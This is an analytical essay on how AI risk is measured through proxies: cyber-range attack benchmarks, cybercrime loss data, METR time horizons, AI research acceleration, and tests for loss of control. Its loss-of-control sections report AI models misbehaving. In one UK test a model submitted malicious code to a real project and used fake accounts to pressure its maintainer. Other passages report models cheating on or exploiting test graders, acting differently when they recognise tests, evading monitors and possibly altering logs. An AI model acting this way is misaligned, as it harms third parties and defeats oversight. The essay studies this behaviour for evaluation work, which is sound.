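Cybench, one of the two benchmarks, soon stopped being useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of it in 2025, but by July 2026 the best score was about 93%. Anterola and colleagues therefore excluded it as saturated when they extended the method in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which looks for minimum thresholds that all companies could share.

Their main indicator is a cyber range, a simulated company network in which an AI agent attempts a 32-step attack. A range tests whether a model can combine many skills in one long operation.

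| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (with a tenth of the others' token budget) | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer should strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of complete attacks is distinguishable from zero, meaning that an exact lower confidence bound on the rate is above zero. One successful run is enough to meet this requirement, although they intended it to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the outcome. A model with a true success rate of 5% would cross the threshold 40% of the time in ten runs and 79% of the time in 30. The number of runs therefore has to be fixed in advance, as they recommend, and a regulator would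 have to choose it as carefully as the threshold.

Ten runs are also too few to rank the best models. If GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were equally capable, a gap as wide as two successes to six would still occur about 17% of the time. A model that fails all ten runs could have a success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence, although Anterola and colleagues list such models as below 5%. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million also improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so an attacker who uses more tokens than the testers may succeed where they recorded a failure.

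To estimate harm, Anterola and colleagues divided $500 billion of yearly cybercrime losses among ten types of attack. They then chose plausible values for how many extra attempts AI would bring and how many of those would succeed. For the two types most like the range, they took the success rate from the range itself. In the case of ransomware against large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI, 10% more with it, and $4 million in harm per success:

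5,000 extra attempts × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

Across all ten types, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm if the public could use it. Most of this does not depend on the range, since a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, nearly all from phishing, ransomware against small companies and other common crimes. No benchmark determined the values for those crimes.

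The success rate of 0.60 is doubtful as well. Anterola and colleagues also calculated the chance of a complete attack by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, mostly borrowed from the earlier ransomware scenario, and got 0.084. They treat the sevenfold difference as an open question. Using 0.084 would lower the total to about $52.4 billion.

They place little weight on the exact total and emphasise that it exceeds the $1 billion figure in California's SB 53 even if cybercrime losses are at the low end of the estimates. Almost any assumption that AI helps criminals would put the total above $1 billion, which is only 0.2% of $500 billion. The comparison is also uneven, because the law's figure applies to a single incident and the estimate covers a year of attacks. If the developer gave access only to vetted customers, the estimate would fall to $0.32 billion, but that depends on assumptions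 about how well vetting works.

The paper reaches different kinds of conclusion for the other two risks it covers. For biology, it found too little evidence to set a threshold. Nobody can observe any of the three quantities in the formula, and no validated test covers the whole path to an attack and still leaves room for better models to score higher. Anterola and colleagues say experts would first have to estimate how much AI helps with the practical stages that hold attackers back.

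For AI research, the paper proposes a limit on the speed of AI progress instead of using expected harm, because automated research could lead to harm in many ways. A model would cross the limit if it caused AI progress to run at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher on Anthropic's capability index than Claude Opus 4.5, which was released 134 days earlier. That gain is about 2.7 times the earlier rate, which is below the limit. Cyber is the only one of the three risks for which the paper gives both a threshold and an estimate of harm, and the threshold does not depend on the estimate.

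### What loss figures can reveal

The $500 billion figure comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026). They examined 27 earlier estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year, and warn that security companies may inflate such figures for publicity. For their own estimate, they extrapolated from a US survey of individuals and a UK survey of businesses to the whole world. This gave losses of about $200 billion for individuals and $200 billion for businesses, and they added $100 billion of spending on cyber defence. Their 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. People reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about 3% of the global estimate.

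If AI raised global cyber losses by 10%, or $50 billion, comparing estimates from before and after would not reveal the change, because either estimate could be wrong by hundreds of billions. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to directly detect gradual increases due to AI.

However, an analyst can be very uncertain about the level of losses and still measure how they change. Let L₁ and L₂ be the true losses in two years, and suppose a survey records a share k of them each time. The recorded ratio is

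(k × L₂) / (k × L₁) = L₂ / L₁

A survey that recorded only 3% of losses would still show a 10% rise correctly if it recorded 3% in both years, because the share cancels out when the years are compared. A survey that asks a similar sample the same questions every year comes closer to recording a constant share than a count of complaints, which also rises when more victims decide to report.

Losses are harder to interpret because they change for many reasons. According to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025, to $20.877 billion. The number of complaints rose by at least 16%, so there were more victims or more of them came forward. Ransom payments are even less stable. Murray and colleagues cite figures from the security company Sophos in which the average payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in another.

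If the annual growth of losses in a reliable survey normally varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an extra 10 points in one year would be unremarkable. If AI added 10 points to growth every year, an analyst who knew the normal growth rate would need about four years of data to see a difference of two standard errors. An analyst who had to estimate the normal rate from an equally long earlier period would need eight years of data with AI. Analysts can therefore detect a lasting effect in a consistent series, but only after several more generations of models have come out.

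Anterola and colleagues calculated added harm of $67.9 billion, which is 13.6% of their baseline. That is about half the percentage by which losses reported to the FBI rose last year, so one year of such data could not confirm or refute their estimate. Predictions of larger increases are easier to test. In the companion paper on methods, Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly estimates of harm showed no effect, the modellers would know to review the model.

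Splitting the losses by type of crime would make the test sharper. BountyBench and similar benchmarks measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, but fraud caused 85% of the losses reported in 2025. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists $8.6 billion for investment fraud and $435 million for data breaches. If AI doubled the losses from data breaches, the total would rise by only 2%. An analyst could instead check whether losses from break-ins grow faster than losses from frauds that need no hacking. This comparison would still be imperfect because criminals use stolen data to commit fraud, as Lukosiute and colleagues point out.

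The FBI has also begun to count AI-related complaints. There were 22,364 in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). These losses were about 4% of all reported losses. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the figure a minimum, which is reasonable for crimes that involved AI, since many victims never learn that a voice or a profile was fake. But the losses that AI caused could be lower than this figure, because some of these victims would have lost money to the same criminals anyway.

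Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for evidence closer to the criminals, such as AI-written code in malware, discussions of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in the labour market for fraud. If scores on a hacking benchmark rose for two years and none of these indicators changed, that would be a reason to doubt the benchmark as a proxy, even without a reliable figure for total losses.

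### Mythos Preview and the PHP flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anterola and colleagues cite the review as a reason to track the two skills separately. They also note that TitanCA, a system of cooperating AI agents, had found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software.

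A single cyber score would have hidden this difference. A jump in exploitation is alarming if criminals already know of many flaws but struggle to write working exploits, and it matters less if they mainly lack flaws to exploit. Loss figures can't show which case applies to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic kept the model from the general public and a low number of attacks with it would partly reflect that restriction.

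The flaws discovered in October in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, provide a more open test. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026), security researchers reported two critical flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, and the fixes came out on 21 October. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget recounts in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation.

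AI helped people find serious flaws in very widely used software, so high scores on tests of finding flaws were a fair guide to that part of the risk. The scores were no guide to how many criminals would try to use the flaws or how quickly website owners would react. The break-ins at the decoy servers confirm that an attack could succeed against an unprotected target, but they can't be used to estimate the chance of success against a typical website, which fell as owners installed the fixes.

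The lack of mass exploitation is only weak evidence that the fears were exaggerated. Five days is a short time, some intrusions go unnoticed for longer, and people had acted on the warning. The precautions also had a cost, but the estimate of $500 billion a year would exclude much of it, because Lukosiute and colleagues leave out business interruptions.

Both sets of risk models leave out the help that AI gives defenders, and the PHP case is stronger evidence against doing so. Murray and colleagues left it out because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. Anterola and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound because it has the same omission, and calculate that it would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion if defensive AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from common crimes. As far as the reports show, defenders found the PHP flaws first. If someone recorded when many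 such flaws were discovered, fixed and first used in a real attack, analysts could see whether attackers gain on defenders as exploitation scores rise.

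## AI research and loss of control: proxies for risks with little precedent

Surveys eventually record cybercrime losses, even if the figures are poor. Two other risks have left almost no losses to count. One is that AI speeds up its own development so much that safeguards and laws can't keep pace. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop them. Writers often discuss the two together, because faster research would leave less time to learn how to control the systems it produces. But they need different evidence, since a company can try to measure the speed of its research every month, whereas loss of control depends on what models do when they have a choice.

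### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known proxy for AI's ability to do AI research is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation estimates it. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which we can write as

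P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where P is the agent's chance of success, t the task's length for a person, h the horizon, and β how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. With a horizon of four hours and an invented β of 0.9, an agent would complete 78% of one-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. An agent's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR times people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, so someone who knew the code well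 would need less time.

The growth rate of the time horizon is more reliable than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a regulator who set a threshold at 40 hours could act a little over four months early or late because of the human timings alone.

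A steady doubling time for AI time horizons doesn't mean that ability grows steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time people need to do it. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller improvement in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An analyst who saw horizons rise quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range could wrongly conclude that AI research had sped up, when the tasks in that range simply differ little in difficulty.

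### The November update

The 3.6-month doubling time comes from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. They also reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months is one doubling every 4.2 months, but this comparison mixes old tasks with new ones.

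The old tasks can't show how fast the best models are improving. METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more, and METR now regards any measurement above 16 hours on that set as unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. A horizon of 12 hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would have reached about 75 hours by the November update. Starting from the interval's lower bound of 5.3 hours gives 33 hours, much closer to the 27 that METR found. Either the old set overstated what Opus 4.6 could do, or the new tasks are harder than old tasks of the same length.

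Changing the tasks used to measure horizons makes forecasts hard to check. In January, Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, but by March thought this was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January guess, but it comes from different tasks, so we can't tell from it which view was right.

Harder tasks are also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 specialist hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. At the current pace, AI models' time horizons would exceed 32 hours within months.

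The other problem, which money would not solve, is that research depends on judgement. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, and the accelerations that Epoch AI found were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Researchers also have to decide which questions are worth months of work, and nobody can score those decisions automatically. METR has begun to test such skills. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers mark them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.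 METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Ratings such as "borderline" don't give a doubling time, and researchers may change their standards as models improve.

### Tasks from real research

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) uses a measure that is closer to the outcome. It estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete, without human help, the research tasks that staff give them. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the rates for two lengths of task.

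| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we fit METR's curve to these figures, with each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint, the agents' horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which is a doubling every five months. The estimate is rough because each curve has only two points, but it suggests that horizons on real research are growing at roughly the pace METR measures. The October horizon is still only about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. Someone who used METR's horizon to judge how much of OpenAI's research could be handed to agents would correctly conclude that the amount is growing, but would greatly overestimate it.

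The difference has several possible causes. METR's tasks are self-contained, while a researcher's request may depend on last week's conversation. METR found earlier that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. OpenAI's estimates of how long a person would need may also be inaccurate.

OpenAI's success rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over, a weakness that METR's rates don't have. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers split their requests equally between the two types, the overall rate would be 52%. If they sent four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. The rate could also fall as agents improved, if researchers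 began to trust them with harder work.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It cautioned that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than its measures of code, experiments and agent use, because research has many bottlenecks.

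A simple calculation supports that caution. If coding takes up a share s of researchers' time and becomes k times as fast, the whole work speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

provided every result still needs the same amount of coding and other work. If s is a half and k is 8, research becomes only 1.8 times as fast, and even free code would no more than double it. A reader made a similar point in a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of Anthropic's code output. Under these assumptions, a company whose researchers produced more than twice as much code would be producing code that its research didn't need. Researchers may use the extra code to test more ideas, but then the value of the code depends on how good the ideas are.

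Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its research and development tasks at each of several levels of automation. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) extrapolated that trend and forecast that in late 2027 there would be an AI system that a company would prefer to its whole human research staff. The measure covers whole tasks, so it is less misleading than a count of code. But someone has to classify the tasks, and researchers who delegate the easy ones will create new kinds of work that earlier surveys didn't include.

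### Felt speed and measured speed

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is a simpler approach. Anthropic did so for its February 2026 risk report and used the answers to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR's (2026) review found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Staff reports about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, suggested a fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that such a gain is very unlikely if it means that AI is as useful as every employee doing everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

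METR began to distrust such answers after a trial it ran in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Because every programmer did some tasks with AI allowed and some without, differences in skill could not distort the comparison.

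Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval about 2% to 39%).

The slowdown is weak evidence about current tools, which are far better than those of early 2025. But the experts thought the tools had sped them up, even though they were reporting on their own work immediately after doing it. Interviews and surveys at AI companies could contain errors of the same size, in either direction.

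METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a second trial, which began later in 2025. Programmers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both estimates probably understate the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided, so the tasks on which AI helps most were the most likely to be missing. Tasks also became harder to time, because when programmers run several agents at once, it is unclear how much time they spend on each task. Jackson and colleagues expected data on work without AI to disappear as people came to depend on AI, and this was happening among programmers even inside a randomised trial.

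### What outsiders can check at Anthropic

An evaluator with access to a company's records can examine its progress directly. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

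METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence is mostly Anthropic's version of the capability index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

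The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a sudden jump with Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted the data quite well. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump and no other change. The scores of unreleased models rule out that reading, but people outside Anthropic can't test those models.

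Readers can check even less about the cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for a majority of it, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. dprkay quotes an Anthropic researcher who prefers an explanation other than AI, but that explanation is redacted in the report.

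METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. A second evaluator with the same access could show whether others would reach the same judgement. Without one, the public has to rely partly on METR's judgement, because METR is a careful organisation but the index only partly supports its conclusion.

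Access did reveal one discrepancy. In August Anthropic stated publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When the uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3, stating that the speedup is below 2 gives a false impression of precision.

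Even a confirmed twofold speed-up would not settle the main question about risk. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that full automation of AI research now looks closer, because models are better at research than Davidson had realised and are improving faster. Davidson treats whether progress would then accelerate without limit as a separate question, which depends on whether more AI labour keeps producing results when the supply of computing power is fixed. A twofold speed-up counts against the strictest views about bottlenecks, but a shortage of compute could still slow progress later.

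### Why capability is not enough for loss of control

A low score on a capability test can show that a model is too weak to escape human control, but a high score doesn't show whether it would try to. Even a low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. For its evaluation of GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, but the review detected many cases of cheating.

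We can write the expected number of serious incidents in a year as

N × q × s

where N is the number of times a model has the opportunity to do something seriously harmful, q its propensity to try, and s the chance that it gets past the safeguards and succeeds. Suppose that there are ten million opportunities a year and a model tries once in a million. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, there will be an incident every ten years. If a more capable model succeeds one time in five, there will be two a year, though its propensity is the same. Companies also tend to give better models more authority, so N rises as well. The propensity that was tolerable in one generation may be far too high for the next.

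A propensity of one in a million is hard to test for. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, an evaluator would need three million scenarios without a single attempt, by the rule of three, and the model would have to be one that might really try in each scenario.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Researchers can learn more from a small test by measuring how close a model comes to misbehaving. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 test prompts each have a 1% chance of producing a harmful response. An evaluator who runs every prompt once will see no harmful response about 90% of the time. But if similar prompts make up the same share of ten million real requests, the model will give about 1,000 harmful responses. Estimating each prompt's probability of producing a harmful response, instead of counting harmful responses, would reveal this risk.

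*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used such probabilities to forecast how a model would behave across many more prompts than had been tested. The highest probabilities in a sample grow in a regular way as the sample gets bigger, and the paper extended that pattern to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set. It checked the forecasts against larger sets of prompts, for behaviours that included help with dangerous chemistry and choosing to gain power. The method worked for up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and most forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the measured value.

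This is predictive validity, which few safety tests can show. A tenfold error is large, but a forecast with that error could still distinguish a behaviour that will appear once a year from one that will appear every day. The check covers only the extrapolation from a few prompts to many of the same kind. It can't show that the prompts resemble what users will write next year, or that an agent with access to email and money will behave like a model answering a question.

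Forecasts of a model's behavior in actual use are easier to test in principle. A company could rerun past conversations, with identifying details removed, using a new model to write the replies. It could then predict how often the model will lie or cheat after release and compare the prediction with what happens. OpenAI researchers tried this approach in 2025. It suits ordinary conversations better than long tasks with tools, because the old conversations don't contain the results of actions that only the new model would take. A replay also covers only the opportunities to misbehave that earlier models had.

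### The UK test that reached a real project

Evaluators sometimes ask a model whether an action would be wrong, which takes little effort and gives clear answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) provides evidence on whether those answers predict what the model does. In July 2026 the institute was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and safeguards against cyberattacks off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

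Investigators then replayed the scenario and, in some runs, told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. It attacked just as often. When they asked the model about such an attack separately, its answers often described attacking as harmful. If the judgement in those answers had guided its conduct, the information about the target should have reduced the attacks.

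The model may have been able to identify harm, but other things had more influence on its actions once it had a goal to pursue. If so, a questionnaire about ethics measures knowledge, which is consistent with Ren and colleagues' finding that scores on the ETHICS benchmark rise with general capability. Alternatively, the model may have taken the investigators' warning about a real victim for part of the exercise, and so had no reason to change its behaviour. The two explanations have different remedies, and the attack rate alone can't distinguish them. In either case, an evaluator who had relied on the model's answers would have expected fewer attacks than took place.

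Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. They also stated more often that they were in a test.

### When the measurement changes the behaviour

A thermometer slightly warms or cools what it measures, and engineers can correct for that. Evaluation awareness is worse, because its effect can grow from one model to the next without anyone knowing by how much. Let a be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test. The misbehaviour rate that the evaluator measures is then

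a × q₁ + (1 − a) × q₂

where q₁ is the rate when the model recognises the test and q₂ the rate when it doesn't. Behaviour in real use depends on q₂, unless the model wrongly takes real work for a test. Suppose that q₁ is 0.5% and q₂ is 4%. If an older model recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate is 3.3%. If its successor recognises 80%, the measured rate falls to 1.2%. The successor looks almost two-thirds safer, but would behave exactly like the older model in use.

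Excluding the runs in which the model mentions a test helps only a little. If the newer model mentions the test in half of the runs in which it recognises one, the rate in the remaining runs is still only 1.7%. The model may also recognise extreme scenarios most easily, in which case the remaining runs will mostly involve mild scenarios.

The invented numbers illustrate a real effect. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against acting covertly. Its rate of covert actions across a range of tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often showed that they recognised the tests, and the researchers found that this awareness itself lowered the rate of covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore exist only in tests. The same doubt applies to the newer Claude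 models in the UK replays and to Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's audit.

Researchers have tried to reduce the effect by making tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real use. A live internet connection makes a test more realistic still, but the UK incident showed that such a test can harm real people. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tried another approach with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test, and in some tests the model then behaved somewhat worse. This gives an idea of how much awareness matters, but suppressing those patterns may change other things too, and the altered model is not quite the one people will use.

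Companies can also monitor models during real work, where there is no test for the model to recognise. This works only if agents can't evade the monitors. METR's *Updates* lists exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI in which outside testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor internal agents, and found new weaknesses each time.

### How soon a wrong proxy would be found out

A proxy for the speed of AI research can be wrong for months, but probably not for many years. Companies release models every few weeks, so an index that had stopped tracking their abilities would soon fail to match what users could do with them. Forecasters have already been corrected this way once. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published forecasts of AI progress, and even the most aggressive gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up that progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November.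 METR's figures imply a factor of about 1.7. Within three months of publishing, Lifland's group was looking for the mistake in its model.

That correction depended on a company giving evaluators access. People with only public data could have argued for much longer about whether anything had changed, and they still can't verify how much of the change is due to AI. A wrong proxy also matters more here than in slower fields. If research is running at twice its old speed and people take six months to notice, a year's worth of progress at the old rate will have happened by then.

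Developers would discover some errors in their estimates of propensity even faster. Suppose a developer predicts one case of a minor misbehaviour, such as faking a test result, in every 100,000 runs, and the true rate is ten times higher. Good monitoring would find about ten cases in 100,000 runs instead of one. The chance of seeing at least five is 97% at the true rate and 0.4% at the predicted one. A widely used agent could complete that many runs in a day.

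The same evidence would be of little use for detecting a model that misbehaves only when it expects to succeed. Such a model would behave well in tests it recognised, and in ordinary work that offered it nothing worth the risk. Its record would look like a harmless model's until it gained enough access or ability to act. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and recommended protecting the tools that record what agents do as strictly as other critical security systems. An agent that could alter those records might reduce the count of ten cases in 100,000 runs to one.

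## Using proxies in rules before they are validated

Every few weeks, governments and companies have to decide whether to test, restrict or release new models, so they base their rules on the proxies they have. But a rule can make a proxy worse. If a score can block a release, the company has a reason to change the score, and it can sometimes do that without changing the risk.

### Goodhart's law

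In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Several mechanisms go by this name, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts them into four types.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that scores lowest on a test of dangerous biology. If the versions' true danger and the test's error vary by the same amount, the chosen version will on average be only half as far below the others in danger as in score, because the other half of the gap in score comes from test error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, but the developer can correct for it by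 testing the chosen version again.

Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes a proxy to values where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary models, a lower rate of misbehaviour in tests probably means better behaviour in use. But a developer who keeps selecting for lower rates may end up with a model that scores near zero because it recognises the tests.

In causal Goodhart, the regulator's intervention breaks the relation between the proxy and what it measures. Training compute and capability correlate partly because the companies with the most chips also employ the best researchers. Capping compute doesn't move those researchers, so capability may fall by less than the correlation suggests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI training. If informative answers tend to be long, rewarding length will produce longer answers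 that are no more informative.

Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the (possibly untrue) story that the British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A developer who makes a dangerous model look weak does something similar. The model can also be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes its models as too weak to manipulate their scores deliberately, but calls it plausible that later ones will. AI agents have since raised their scores by exploiting the code that marks their tests.

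El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that optimizing a proxy too hard can be merely useless or actively harmful, depending on how often the gap between proxy and goal is very large. An extreme score still mostly reflects the goal if large gaps are rare enough, but if they are common enough, the most extreme scores are mostly errors, and selecting for them can make things worse.

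A proxy can also fail without pressure from a rule, because it never tracked the risk. WMDP's cyber score was a poor way to tell cyber risk from biological risk before any rule used it, and keeping its questions secret would not have helped. The remedy is a better test. But if a proxy worked until a rule depended on it, its replacement may soon fail too. In that case, regulators have to hide the questions, look for manipulation, or attach smaller consequences to the result.

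A regulator can check whether a rule caused a proxy to fail by tracking a second measure that no rule uses. If the two measures moved together for years and diverged soon after the rule took effect, the rule is the likely cause. Evidence from before the rule can't show whether this will happen, because nobody then had a reason to manipulate the proxy.

### A limit on pretraining loss

These problems could arise under Pachocki's proposal for common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would stay within a limit until they reached a specific milestone, such as building a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

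Companies have so far wanted their models' loss to be as low as possible. If a rule limited how low it could go, a company would want to report a loss that was too high for its model's capabilities, which is easy to do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discusses how in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). A model could remain very capable without using the letter Z. If it gave Z a probability of zero, its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

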